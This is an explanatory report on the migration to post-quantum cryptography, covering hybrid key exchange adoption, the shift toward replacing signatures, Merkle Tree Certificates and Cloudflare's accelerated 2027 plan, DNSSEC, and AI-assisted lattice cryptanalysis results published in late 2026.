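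Signal and iMessage were among the earliest large services to adopt quantum-safe key exchange. Signal protected the start of new conversations in 2023 and later key changes within a conversation in 2025. Apple added protection to iMessage in 2024. Both services turn it on by default. In April 2025, *State of the Post-Quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2025) listed them among the systems already using post-quantum key agreement "at a huge scale", and in December 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) still listed both as users of ML-KEM. Each company writes the software at both ends of a conversation, so it doesn't need anyone else to agree on a method.

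IPsec moved much more slowly. Companies use it to build virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted tunnels that join their offices and data centres across the internet. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare opened a hybrid key exchange to all customers of its IPsec service (Cloudflare, 2026, *Post-quantum encryption for Cloudflare IPsec is generally available*). The two ends first run a classical exchange and use the resulting key to encrypt a second exchange with ML-KEM, then mix both results into the keys for the tunnel. Cloudflare tested it successfully with Cisco's 8000 Series routers and Fortinet equipment running FortiOS 7.6.6 or later.

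It did not yet work with equipment from Palo Alto Networks. A 2023 standard allowed IPsec devices to add up to seven further key exchanges but did not specify which algorithms to use. Some manufacturers shipped their own choices, and a full specification for ML-KEM appeared only in late 2025. Cloudflare thinks part of the delay came from the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals and needs special hardware and a dedicated link. General availability only gives customers the option of using the hybrid, and a company whose office router is too old or comes from an incompatible manufacturer has to upgrade or replace it first.

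WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol, uses only X25519 for key exchange in its standard design, though the two ends can also mix in a symmetric key that they have agreed on some other way. According to Cloudflare's documentation, an organisation can also send traffic from older applications through a post-quantum tunnel without changing the applications. This protects the data from anyone recording traffic in the tunnel, but not before it enters or after it leaves.

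### Why encryption moved first

Cloudflare enabled quantum-safe key exchange on its servers in October 2022, but more than a year later under 3% of human requests used it. Then a few browser makers turned it on in ordinary updates, and the share passed half by the end of October 2025. Visitors only had to let their browsers update, and site owners on Cloudflare didn't have to change anything.

The design of the hybrid key exchange made its spread possible. Browsers and servers can adopt it at different times, because they fall back to the old exchange if either lacks the new one. The keys last for one connection, so nobody has to reissue or distribute them, and no third party has to approve them. Certificates depend on many more organisations, so Cloudflare writes that encryption takes "one big push" but expects authentication to take years.

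Government plans seem to have mattered less than these defaults. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the deployment they measured with the policies of seven countries and the European Union, and found little connection to deadlines or priority sectors. Policies may still have helped indirectly, since a US government agency wrote the standard that everyone adopted.

The remaining servers are harder to convert, because someone has to upgrade each of them. New versions of the widely used software libraries OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Go turn the hybrid on by default, which Cloudflare believes sped up adoption in 2025. Even so, support among its customers' servers grew by only about 0.4 percentage points a month between February and September 2026. At that pace, fewer than a third would support the hybrid by the end of 2029. Growth may well speed up as operators install the new libraries, but many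 operators must also move to TLS 1.3, because the hybrid does not exist for older versions. Across the seven TLS services that the Bitsight team scanned, 43% of successful connections reached a server without TLS 1.3.

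## Forged signatures and why they moved up the list

A browser that uses the hybrid key exchange still checks a website's identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. The hybrid protects recorded traffic from later decryption, but someone with a working CRQC could still forge the signature, pose as the website and complete the key exchange with the victim. In March 2026 Google made defending against this attack its priority, and Cloudflare did the same two weeks later.

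### What a forger could do

Owners often guard their private signing keys in special hardware, but an attacker with a CRQC could calculate them from the public keys without breaking into anything. The attacker's signatures would then pass the same mathematical check as the owner's.

| Private key | Normal use | What a forger could do |
|---|---|---|
| Website's certificate key | Prove the site's identity | Pose as the site to visitors whose traffic the forger can intercept |
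| Administrator's login key | Open a remote session on a server | Log in with the administrator's rights |
| Identity provider's key | Vouch for a company's staff when they log in elsewhere | Log in as any employee |
| Certificate authority's key | Sign websites' certificates | Issue certificates for sites the forger doesn't own |
| Software maker's key | Sign updates | Make devices accept a malicious program |

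A company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals might store its public key in every pump, so that the pumps install only updates with a matching signature. An attacker who has derived the private key can sign a malicious program, but still has to get it to the pumps, for example by breaking into the company's download server. The pumps would normally reject a malicious file from that server, but they would install this one because its signature is valid. The program could then disable the pumps or block the company's later updates, and the same key would work on every pump of that model in every hospital.

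After an ordinary key theft, the company could switch to a new key. A new elliptic-curve key would help little against a CRQC, which could break it too. The company would have to move the pumps to post-quantum signatures, using an update the pumps still accept.

Its engineers would probably suspect theft before they suspected a quantum computer. In a conference talk on 8 March, *Updates on Google's PQC migration*, Schmieg (2026) describes a surprise Q-Day as a "string of unrelated compromises" that has probably gone on for some time before anyone recognises the cause.

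### Why signatures could wait

In *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Google cryptographers Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux (2024) called encryption the most urgent case because attackers could already be storing traffic to decrypt later. They gave software signatures a "relatively relaxed timeline", although they wrote that threats to authenticity were often "far more wide-reaching and devastating" than threats to confidentiality. Their ranking therefore reflected when each attack could begin. Forgery has to wait for a working cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and they estimated that the main risk of a CRQC was ten to fifteen years away.

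Waiting had advantages too. NIST was looking for schemes with smaller signatures, and engineers could use the time to redesign protocols that assume signatures are short. Valsorda had spent months drafting an article that recommended this approach. Cloudflare still accepts the reasoning if Q-Day is distant, since post-quantum certificates would then add effort but no security.

Mosca's inequality shows how much depends on the date. For a signature that only has to hold during a connection, the secrecy period x drops out, and the organisation is too late if

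y > z,

where y is the time it needs to replace its signatures and z the time until Q-Day. Suppose the work takes five years from the end of 2026. With Q-Day at the end of 2035, the organisation has four years to spare. With Q-Day at the end of 2030, it finishes a year late even if it starts at once. The 25-year medical record, by contrast, failed the test for both dates. An earlier Q-Day therefore changes the plan for signatures more than the plan for encryption.

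Delaying post-quantum signatures does no harm until Q-Day, when every old key still in use becomes vulnerable. With encryption the harm starts earlier, because each year of delay adds to the recorded traffic that attackers will be able to decrypt after Q-Day.

### The argument of spring 2026

Schmieg concluded in the talk that signatures matter more on an emergency timeline. On 25 March Google said it had changed its threat model "to prioritize PQC migration for authentication services" and recommended that other engineering teams do the same. Cloudflare wrote in April that "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic". Valsorda abandoned his draft because a deadline of 2029 instead of 2035 left no time for the redesign.

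Their argument combines a guess about Q-Day with a much better supported claim that replacing signatures takes years. Banerjee and colleagues expect upgraded and old systems to have to work side by side on an unprecedented scale. Adding a new kind of signature does not stop forgery by itself, since a forger would use the old kind. Everyone who checks signatures also has to stop accepting the old kind, which they cannot do until the people and machines they deal with have switched to the new kind.

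Many websites keep a visitor logged in with a signed token stored in a cookie, and post-quantum signatures can be too large to fit. A cookie can hold at most 4,096 bytes. The middle version of ML-DSA produces a 3,309-byte signature, which grows to 4,412 bytes when converted to the text format these tokens use. That exceeds the limit before the token has any other content. Schmieg and colleagues recommend using tokens that the server can look up in its own records instead, but for many services that means redesigning how logins work.

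Schmieg gives an example of how long the chain of dependencies can get. Google wanted the hybrid key exchange on its corporate network, which requires TLS 1.3. Its Windows computers identify themselves with a key stored in a security chip. The key has to be RSA because a Microsoft remote-access system also uses it and supports no other kind. TLS 1.3 accepts RSA keys only with a particular signature method, and the chip's ten-year-old specification contains a mistake in that method, so an old flaw in signatures was blocking an upgrade to encryption.

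Products also lag on post-quantum signatures. In October, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that products were shipping with post-quantum key exchange but that support for signatures trailed, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. Google is building ML-DSA into Android 17. TechSpot reported that app signing in the Play Store will follow and that developers will have to change how they sign and verify their apps.

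The last step is to replace passwords and access tokens that passed through the old systems. Otherwise, an attacker who has recovered an administrator's password from a recorded connection could still get in, even if the company's post-quantum signatures are perfect. Neglecting encryption can therefore undo the work on authentication. This step comes last because a new password sent over an old connection is exposed again.

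### How the first machines would change the priorities

A slow CRQC is best used to break a few valuable keys, so Schmieg expects its likely targets to include certificate authorities, identity providers and the public logs of issued certificates. Valsorda thinks even one broken key a month could be catastrophic.

Fast quantum computers would make secret decryption more attractive, which weakens the case for putting signatures first but does not remove the threat of forgery. A state that had secretly read traffic for years could still forge signatures in a war, when disabling an enemy's equipment might matter more than secrecy. Schmieg and colleagues also expected criminals to use quantum computers for extortion and industrial espionage if access became cheap.

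A slow, expensive quantum computer would threaten most organisations only indirectly. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare asked why anyone would use a quantum computer while software has unpatched flaws and employees click malicious links. An attacker with such a computer is unlikely to start with a hospital that has weak passwords, but might start with the company that signs the software for the hospital's pumps. PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines* therefore recommends an earlier deadline for anyone whose keys, if broken, would expose many others. PQShield sells post-quantum products, but its reasoning holds regardless of exactly when such a computer arrives.

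### Two orders of priority

The US government still puts encryption first. The June executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), sets the deadline for key exchange on the most important federal systems a year before the one for signatures. Putting encryption first makes sense because adversaries may be recording data now, the algorithms are ready, and each upgrade immediately protects new traffic. The order's deadlines alone would let agencies start on signatures early, but the memorandum that implements it, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), schedules key exchange for 2028 to 2030 and signatures for a separate phase in 2031. An agency that followed this schedule literally would still depend on forgeable signatures if Q-Day came in 2030.

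Google's cloud business plans to finish in the same order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*, it aims to deal with stored-traffic attacks by the end of 2027 and forged signatures by the end of 2028. Ivezic (2026), in *Google Cloud Put Dates on Its PQC Migration*, argues that this doesn't break a promise, because urgent work can still finish later when it depends on standards bodies, browser makers and certificate authorities. Google can enable a new key exchange on its own servers without waiting for them. Giving signatures priority therefore means starting that work sooner and assigning more people to it, though it may still finish last.

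Google and Cloudflare were also in an unusual position when they changed their priorities, because signatures were the largest job they had left. Google had protected its internal traffic in 2023, its consumer services in 2024 and its services for business customers in February 2026, a month before the announcement. Cloudflare had protected most of its products too. Their advice is not a reason for an organisation that still uses the old key exchange to delay replacing it.

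| Question | Favours encryption first | Favours signatures first |
|---|---|---|
| When is Q-Day? | Long after the organisation could replace its signatures | Before it could finish, or soon after |
| What are the first machines like? | Fast and numerous | Slow and few |
| How long must the data stay secret? | Decades | Days or months |
| Which key exchange is in use? | The old one | A post-quantum one |
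| What do the signing keys control? | One website or service | Many devices, accounts or other keys |

Nobody can yet answer the first two questions. CyberScoop reported that Matthew Green is betting against a cryptographically relevant quantum computer even by 2035. If he is right, a rushed migration would leave systems with large signatures that better designs might have avoided. Ivezic found that a Google Cloud product's documentation cites Google's March post for the belief that quantum computers could break TLS's public-key cryptography as soon as 2029, although the post contains no such forecast.

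Organisations can answer the other three questions for themselves. A hospital with long-lived records and an old key exchange should fix the key exchange first, which may take little more than a software update. The pump maker should start on its signing keys at once, even if it has not finished upgrading its encryption. Most organisations can do the quick work on encryption while they begin the slow work on signatures. They have to choose between them only where the same few specialists must do both.

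### Signatures that must last for decades

Google Cloud calls signatures that must stay valid for decades "high-value targets" for quantum attacks. How to protect them depends on who checks them and whether anyone can change how they are checked.

Suppose two companies electronically sign a 30-year lease in 2026. After Q-Day, a forger could derive one company's old key and sign a different lease with a 2026 date. The real lease would also lose its value as evidence, because either company could claim that its own signature was forged.

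A trusted time-stamp can prevent this. A time-stamping service signs a statement that a document with a certain fingerprint existed on a certain date. If the service uses a post-quantum signature and stamps the signed lease before Q-Day, a court can see that the companies' signatures existed before anyone could have forged them. A time-stamp with an RSA signature could also be forged, so archives that hold such stamps need to add post-quantum stamps over them. They can do this for millions of documents without contacting the signers. The companies could also sign the lease again with ML-DSA, but one may have closed or may now want to escape the deal. Either remedy has to be applied before Q-Day, which may pass without an announcement.

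Time-stamps do not help with firmware, the basic software built into a device. When a device starts, it uses a public key, often burned into the chip, to check the firmware's signature. It does not check when the signature was made, so a new forgery would pass. Signing the genuine firmware again with ML-DSA would not help, because the chip cannot check the new signature and would still accept the old kind. The owner would have to replace the chip, and usually the whole device. Schmieg and colleagues therefore treated firmware as an exception in 2024. They compared long-lived devices to data that attackers are already recording, and recommended the hash-based SLH-DSA for such devices.

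Cloud customers have a similar problem with hardware attestation, in which a processor uses a built-in key to prove what software it is running. In April, Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum versions and warned that they might not be ready in time. By August, the outlook had improved somewhat. Ivezic reports that Google named several post-quantum foundations for secure hardware, including OpenTitan, a chip design that already supports a quantum-secure start-up check. Google also said replacing some physical components might take until after 2029.

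Passports fall between leases and firmware. The issuing country signs the personal data on the chip, and many passports are valid for ten years, so one issued in December 2026 could still open a border gate in late 2036. A forger with the country's signing key could create chip data for an invented person and backdate it, but would still need a convincing booklet. Governments can update the gates, but they generally cannot rewrite the chip in a passport already issued, so they would have to issue a new passport to replace the signature. Time-stamps would help only if the gates rejected passports without them. A country could check its own passports against a list of those it has issued, but foreign border officers would need access to that list. If a country switched to post-quantum signatures at the start of 2030 without recalling old passports, the last of them would stay valid until the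 end of 2039.

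## Replacing certificates on the web, and Cloudflare's 2029 plan

By early December 2026, 73% of people's connections to Cloudflare used a post-quantum key exchange, but the certificates on those connections were still classical, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Post-quantum signatures are so large that browser makers want a new certificate format to go with them. The leading design is Merkle Tree Certificates, and the first for public use are due in early 2027.

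### Five signatures in one connection

Certificates are harder to replace than key exchange because the authorities that issue them, the public logs that record them and the browser makers that decide which authorities to trust all have to upgrade together, as Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) points out.

When a bank's server answers a browser, it typically sends five signatures. The server makes one itself by signing the messages that set up the connection. Two come from the certificate authority, which signs the bank's certificate with an intermediate key and signs that intermediate key with a root key it keeps offline. Two public logs each add one by signing a receipt for the certificate. Anyone can search these logs, so the bank can spot a certificate it never asked for. The server also sends two public keys, its own and the intermediate one. The browser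 already has the root key and the logs' keys.

An elliptic-curve signature and a P-256 key are each about 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA in FIPS 204, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte keys.

Elliptic curves: 5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes

ML-DSA-44: 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

The switch would add 14,276 bytes, about thirteen times what the hybrid key exchange added to the server's reply. The increase would be a little smaller for sites that still use RSA, because RSA signatures already take up at least 256 bytes.

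A server can usually send about ten packets, or 14,600 bytes, before it must wait for the browser to confirm that they arrived. The ML-DSA signatures and keys alone would exceed that and add a round trip. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that handshakes of more than 10 kilobytes would also break roughly 5% of connections on real networks. Cloudflare had delayed the hybrid on links to its customers' servers for years because about 0.34% of them failed.

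Google announced in February that Chrome would not add traditional certificates that use post-quantum cryptography, such as ML-DSA, to its root store, the list of certificate authorities it trusts. Clements (2026) repeated this in May in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*. An authority that wants Chrome to accept its post-quantum certificates therefore has to adopt the new design.

### How a Merkle Tree Certificate works

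The new design removes most of the signatures by having an authority sign many certificates at once. Suppose an authority issues certificates to eight websites, A to H, and the bank is C.

1. The authority checks that each applicant controls its domain. It then adds a record to a public log, linking the domain name to the site's public key.
2. The authority uses a hash function to compute a 32-byte fingerprint of each record. It combines the fingerprints in pairs (A with B, C with D and so on) and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until a single fingerprint, the root of the tree, covers all eight records.
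3. The authority signs the root. Other organisations, called cosigners, can sign it too, which makes it harder for the authority to show different people different versions of the log.
4. The bank gets a certificate containing its record and three fingerprints, those of D, of the pair AB and of the group EFGH.
5. The browser computes the fingerprint of the bank's record and combines it with D's, then with AB's, then with EFGH's. If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the log.

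If a forger replaced the bank's public key with another, the browser would compute a different root. To avoid that, the forger would have to find a false record with the same fingerprint as the real one, and a quantum computer would be little help in finding one.

Doubling the number of certificates adds only one fingerprint to each proof. A tree of about 8.4 million certificates (2^23) needs 23 fingerprints, or 736 bytes. That is within the 700 to 800 bytes Valenta expects at the scale of the web in *MTC experiment early results*, slides from Cloudflare's trial with Chrome.

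The browser also has to know that the root is genuine. Sending the authority's signature on the root with every connection would bring back much of the bulk, so the browser maker can check the signatures on certain roots, called landmarks, and send the landmarks to browsers in advance. The only signature left in the connection is the server's own, which has to be new each time. Browsers then depend on the update service that delivers the landmarks, which needs post-quantum signatures too, because anyone who could forge an update could send browsers a false landmark.

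Most websites should not need new server software to send the new certificates, because server programs generally ignore the authority's signature inside a certificate, according to the designers' slides on transparency.dev. The programs do need to support ML-DSA to sign the connection.

### How much smaller the certificates are

The table counts only signatures, public keys and proofs, and leaves out names, dates and other details.

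| Sent by the server | Elliptic curves, current format | ML-DSA-44, current format | Merkle tree, with landmark | Merkle tree, standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 5 × 64 = 320 | 5 × 2,420 = 12,100 | 2,420 | 3 × 2,420 = 7,260 |
| Public keys | 2 × 64 = 128 | 2 × 1,312 = 2,624 | 1,312 | 1,312 |
| Proof | – | – | 736 | Up to 736 |
| Total in bytes | 448 | 14,724 | 4,468 | Up to 9,308 |

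With a landmark, the server sends less than a third as much data as it would with ML-DSA in the current format, but ten times as much as with elliptic curves. The new handshakes are unlikely to be smaller than today's for a server that signs with ML-DSA-44, because the server's own key and signature already come to 3,732 bytes. Tech Times nonetheless described the new handshakes as smaller.

The standalone certificate is the fallback for browsers that lack the right landmark. This can happen when a certificate is too new for any landmark to cover it, or when a laptop has been switched off for two weeks. The server then also sends the signatures on the root. The table assumes two signatures, one from the authority and one from a cosigner, both made with ML-DSA-44. Each further cosigner would add 2,420 bytes.

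Sites that renew early should rarely need the fallback for a new certificate, because they can keep using their previous certificate until browsers have the next landmark.

Browsers need little storage for landmarks. In the trial, the authority issued a landmark every hour and its certificates were valid for seven days, so a browser had to keep 168 landmarks. Each consists of one or two 32-byte fingerprints, so the full set takes at most 10,752 bytes, which agrees with Valenta's figure of about 10 kilobytes. Browsers need a separate set for each authority, so fifty authorities on the same schedule would take about half a megabyte.

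### What the trial showed

Cloudflare announced the trial in October 2025. It covered about 1,000 domains on Cloudflare's network and half the users of recent versions of Chrome Beta, Chrome's public test version. Cloudflare was not yet a public certificate authority, so an ordinary certificate backed each new one.

The first results, presented at a standards meeting on 16 March 2026, were encouraging. According to *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a blog post by the certificate company ZoTrus, the median handshake took 105 milliseconds with Merkle tree certificates, compared with 116 with ordinary elliptic-curve certificates. At the 90th percentile, the times were 348 and 380 milliseconds. Most browsers received new landmarks within two to three hours, and only 0.5% to 1.5% were out of date at any time.

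The gain in speed may not carry over to post-quantum certificates, because the trial used only classical signatures. Switching the server's key and signature to ML-DSA-44 would add 3,604 bytes to each handshake. The landmark results are more useful because the compact format depends on landmarks, but people who install a test version of Chrome probably update more reliably than the general public. The trial did not test standalone certificates or outside organisations keeping copies of the log.

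### Standards, browsers and authorities

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, is turning the design into a standard. The fifth draft of *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) came out on 24 May, and the IETF was still working on the design in December. People from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, Filippo Valsorda's company, wrote the draft, so two large browser makers helped write the format that their browsers will have to accept.

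Google plans to introduce the certificates in Chrome in stages. Google (2026) wrote in February that in the first quarter of 2027 it would invite operators of public logs to help launch the certificates. To qualify, an operator must have had at least one log that Chrome considered usable before 1 February 2026. Since July, organisations have also been able to apply to have test cosigners added to Chrome.

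Apple committed to the design in September. Apple will require three cosignatures and limit the certificates to seven days, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). Sites that use them will need automatic renewal, because few administrators could replace a certificate by hand every week.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, announced its own plan on 3 June. It aimed to open a test system in the second half of 2026 and issue certificates for real use in 2027, according to a machine-written news summary, DoNews' *Let's Encrypt 推出默克尔树证书应对量子计算威胁* (2026). In November, Let's Encrypt (2026) reported a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to develop the system through the end of 2027. In March, the commercial authority DigiCert had opened a site for trying out the certificates, which Trzupek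 (2026) describes in *Inside DigiCert's MTC Playground*.

Cloudflare is becoming a certificate authority too. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reported in late September that Cloudflare would issue both conventional and Merkle Tree Certificates. Its applications for acceptance by Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending.

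### Cloudflare's dates

In April, Cloudflare set three intermediate milestones toward full post-quantum security in 2029. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the final date to 2027, after US agencies warned of newly discovered weaknesses in some current cryptography.

| Part of the network | April 2026 target | Status in autumn 2026 | Target since 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures between Cloudflare and customers' servers | Mid-2026 | Supported | – |
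| Certificates for visitors | Mid-2027 | Trial completed | Ready to issue by end of March 2027 |
| Cloudflare One | Early 2028 | Not yet supported | End of 2027 |
| All products | 2029 | Signatures on one of eight listed connections | End of 2027 |

Cloudflare met the first milestone roughly on time. In late June it said it had recently begun deploying post-quantum authentication, and by September its documentation listed ML-DSA as supported on links to customers' servers. This was the easiest link to upgrade because Cloudflare and the customer control both ends and can use a certificate authority of the customer's choice, without a browser maker's approval. Customers can use ML-DSA on these links, but only if their own servers also support it.

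Zorz had already reported in September that Cloudflare would start issuing visitors' certificates in the first quarter of 2027, so the March date was not new. Browsers may not accept the certificates as soon as Cloudflare is ready to issue them, and GeekRadar notes that Cloudflare still needs Chrome's approval. If that takes until the summer, visitors will benefit no earlier than Cloudflare promised in its April roadmap.

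The bigger change is for Cloudflare One, the suite that companies use to connect their staff and offices. Its deadline was brought forward by only a few months, but the work had barely begun. In September, six of the eight kinds of connection on Cloudflare's list were marked "Not yet" for post-quantum signatures, including the Cloudflare One client, its office appliance and IPsec tunnels. The visitor connection was "planned". Cloudflare therefore has to finish in 2027 the work it had scheduled over more than two years.

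According to El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026), the new deadline covers all of Cloudflare's products and its internal infrastructure. Cloudflare will also require critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography. The plan sets no deadline for websites or browsers. Ferreira (2026) writes in a headline in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* that Merkle Tree Certificates will replace TLS certificates in 2027, but Cloudflare will keep issuing conventional certificates for older devices.

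In June, Cloudflare criticised the US executive order for never defining "transition". The word could mean that a system supports post-quantum algorithms, prefers them, or has switched the old ones off. Cloudflare's own goal raises the same question. For visitors' connections, "fully post-quantum" in 2027 can hardly mean that Cloudflare will have switched off the old certificates.

### Why supporting the new certificates is not enough

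Suppose the bank has a Merkle Tree Certificate, and an attacker with a CRQC controls the Wi-Fi in a café. When a customer tries to reach the bank, the attacker answers in the bank's place with an old-style certificate and a forged signature. The customer's browser still accepts old-style certificates, so it connects to the attacker. This is a downgrade attack, in which an attacker gets two parties to use weaker protection than they both support. The bank's server never takes part in the connection, so upgrading it does not prevent the attack.

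Cloudflare cites SSLv3, a predecessor of TLS, as a precedent. In 2014, researchers published POODLE, an attack on it. Most connections no longer needed SSLv3, but many servers still allowed it to support old software, and attackers could force newer browsers to fall back to it. Switching it off across the internet took years.

Old certificates will be even harder to retire. Phones and televisions that no longer get updates will never support the new format, and website owners don't want to lose the visitors who use them. Cloudflare has agreed to buy root keys from the certificate authority GlobalSign so that these devices will accept its conventional certificates. Browsers that still get updates could reject old certificates, but doing so before nearly every website has a new one would cut users off from the sites without one.

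A website can safely keep an old certificate for old devices if newer browsers know not to accept one from that site. Cloudflare suggests letting browsers know through either a rule it calls "PQ HSTS" or the public certificate logs.

With ordinary HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), a website sends the browser a rule to refuse unencrypted connections to that site for a set period, often a year. A post-quantum version could work the same way. After one visit using a post-quantum certificate, the browser would refuse old certificates for the bank's site until the rule expired, which would stop the attacker in the café.

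Such a rule would not protect a customer's first visit, because the browser would not have received it yet. Browser makers already ship lists of sites that use ordinary HSTS, and they could do the same for the post-quantum rule. If the bank's post-quantum certificate expired and the bank could not get another, customers with newer browsers could not reach its site until the rule ran out.

Public logs could expose some forgeries. If browsers accepted an old-style certificate only with a receipt from a log, and the logs signed their receipts with post-quantum signatures, a forger would have to submit the false certificate to a log. A bank whose certificate had been forged could find the fake there and raise the alarm, though perhaps only after the forger had robbed some customers. Today's receipts wouldn't provide this protection, because a forger could forge the log's signature too.

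The logs would not reveal an attacker who used the bank's real certificate. The attacker could calculate the private key from the public key in the bank's old certificate, which is already in the logs, and would not need a new one. Replacing that key every week would protect the bank against the fastest machine in the Oratomic paper, which would need about ten days per key, but not against the machine in the Google paper, which would need about twenty minutes. The rule in the browser is therefore the better defence for sites that have to keep an old certificate. The logs help most once a site has given up old certificates, because any that appears after that must be a forgery or a mistake.

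### DNSSEC

Before a browser can connect to the bank, it has to look up the server's address in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so that resolvers, the computers that look them up, can detect false answers. These signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, so a CRQC could forge them.

False DNS records could also undermine post-quantum certificates. Certificate authorities often check who controls a domain by asking the applicant to publish a particular DNS record. An attacker who could forge DNSSEC signatures and intercept the authority's lookups might obtain a genuine Merkle Tree Certificate for the bank. Authorities make this harder by checking from several network locations, and the certificate would appear in a public log. Many domains do not use DNSSEC, and for those a CRQC would add little to the existing risk.

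Large signatures are a bigger problem for DNS than for the web. DNS answers normally travel in a single packet, and operators commonly limit them to 1,232 bytes so that networks don't split them. One ML-DSA-44 signature is almost twice that size. Resolvers can fetch longer answers over TCP, but this is slower and some networks block it.

Falcon, the design behind the delayed FN-DSA standard, would fit better. Its smaller version has 666-byte signatures and 897-byte keys, so an ordinary answer with one signature fits within the limit. An answer with two keys and a signature is 2,460 bytes, which exceeds the limit.

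DNSSEC is probably years behind web certificates. In June, Cloudflare said that standards for post-quantum TLS certificates were close, while those for many other protocols were "only starting". As with other signatures, waiting does no harm before Q-Day. But every chain of DNSSEC signatures normally leads back to a single root key, so that key is an obvious target for a slow CRQC. Replacing it is slow because resolvers all over the world have to trust the new key first. The first replacement kept the same algorithm, but it still took place a year late, in October 2018, because too many resolvers were not ready.

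## Weaknesses found with AI in 2026, and protection against a flawed algorithm

Most migration plans assume that only a quantum computer can break the old algorithms and that the new ones will hold. Both assumptions came into question in late 2026, when AI companies reported weaknesses they had found with unreleased models. Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it is far too slow to use. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use and are keeping the details secret.

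News reports often conflated the secret weaknesses with the lattice research. On 2 December, Otto linked an NSA warning to the lattice research. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to that research.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
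| What they concern | Structured lattices | Some cryptography now in use, not named |
| Publication | 30 November 2026 | None |
| Effect on ML-KEM and ML-DSA | None at the sizes in use | None, according to the companies |
| Need for a quantum computer | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |

### The lattice papers

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later. In the meantime, rumours spread, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes the quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

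A structured lattice consists of blocks that each follow a repeating pattern. Two numbers describe its size: n, the size of a block, and k, which counts the blocks. The best attacks known before took exponential time, so the work multiplied with every small increase in size. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack's running time for a fixed k is

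n^O(log n),

which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. It grows much more slowly than an exponential as n increases. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

The "O" in the formula leaves out a constant, and a large constant can make an attack useless at the sizes used in practice. The table uses an invented constant of 20 to show the effect. Neither column shows how much work a real attack would take.

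| Block size n | Exponential: 2^n steps | Quasi-polynomial: n^(20 log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^16,384 | 2^3,920 |

In this example, the quasi-polynomial attack is much faster for very large blocks but much slower for small ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256. Their stronger versions add more blocks instead of enlarging them, so no version of either standard comes near the block sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

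CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimated that breaking the smallest versions of both standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Google's circuit for breaking ECC-256 needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates. A quantum computer would be able to break any elliptic-curve key long before it could run Anthropic's attack.

The papers still matter for the long term. Cryptographers had generally assumed that the repeating pattern gave an attacker no important advantage, and the best practical attacks ignore it, but Anthropic's attack exploits it. CIRG expects improvements soon, though it doesn't know whether they will make the sizes in use easier to attack. Anthropic became "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, but it still counts them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

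Confidence in unstructured lattices, which have no repeating pattern, rose. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. It also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. CIRG treats the results for unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure. But the strength of such evidence depends on how much effort went into the search, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how hard they worked on each.

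CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Researchers will probably study structured lattices much more closely now that two new lines of attack on them have appeared in a short time.

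### Advice for users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA

On 1 December, Trail of Bits advised organisations that already use the new standards to "do nothing" for now. Ryan considered hurried changes more dangerous, because an administrator who rushes to replace keys or settings may make a mistake that exposes data. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards. In the longer run, he advised organisations to prepare for a change of key size or algorithm.

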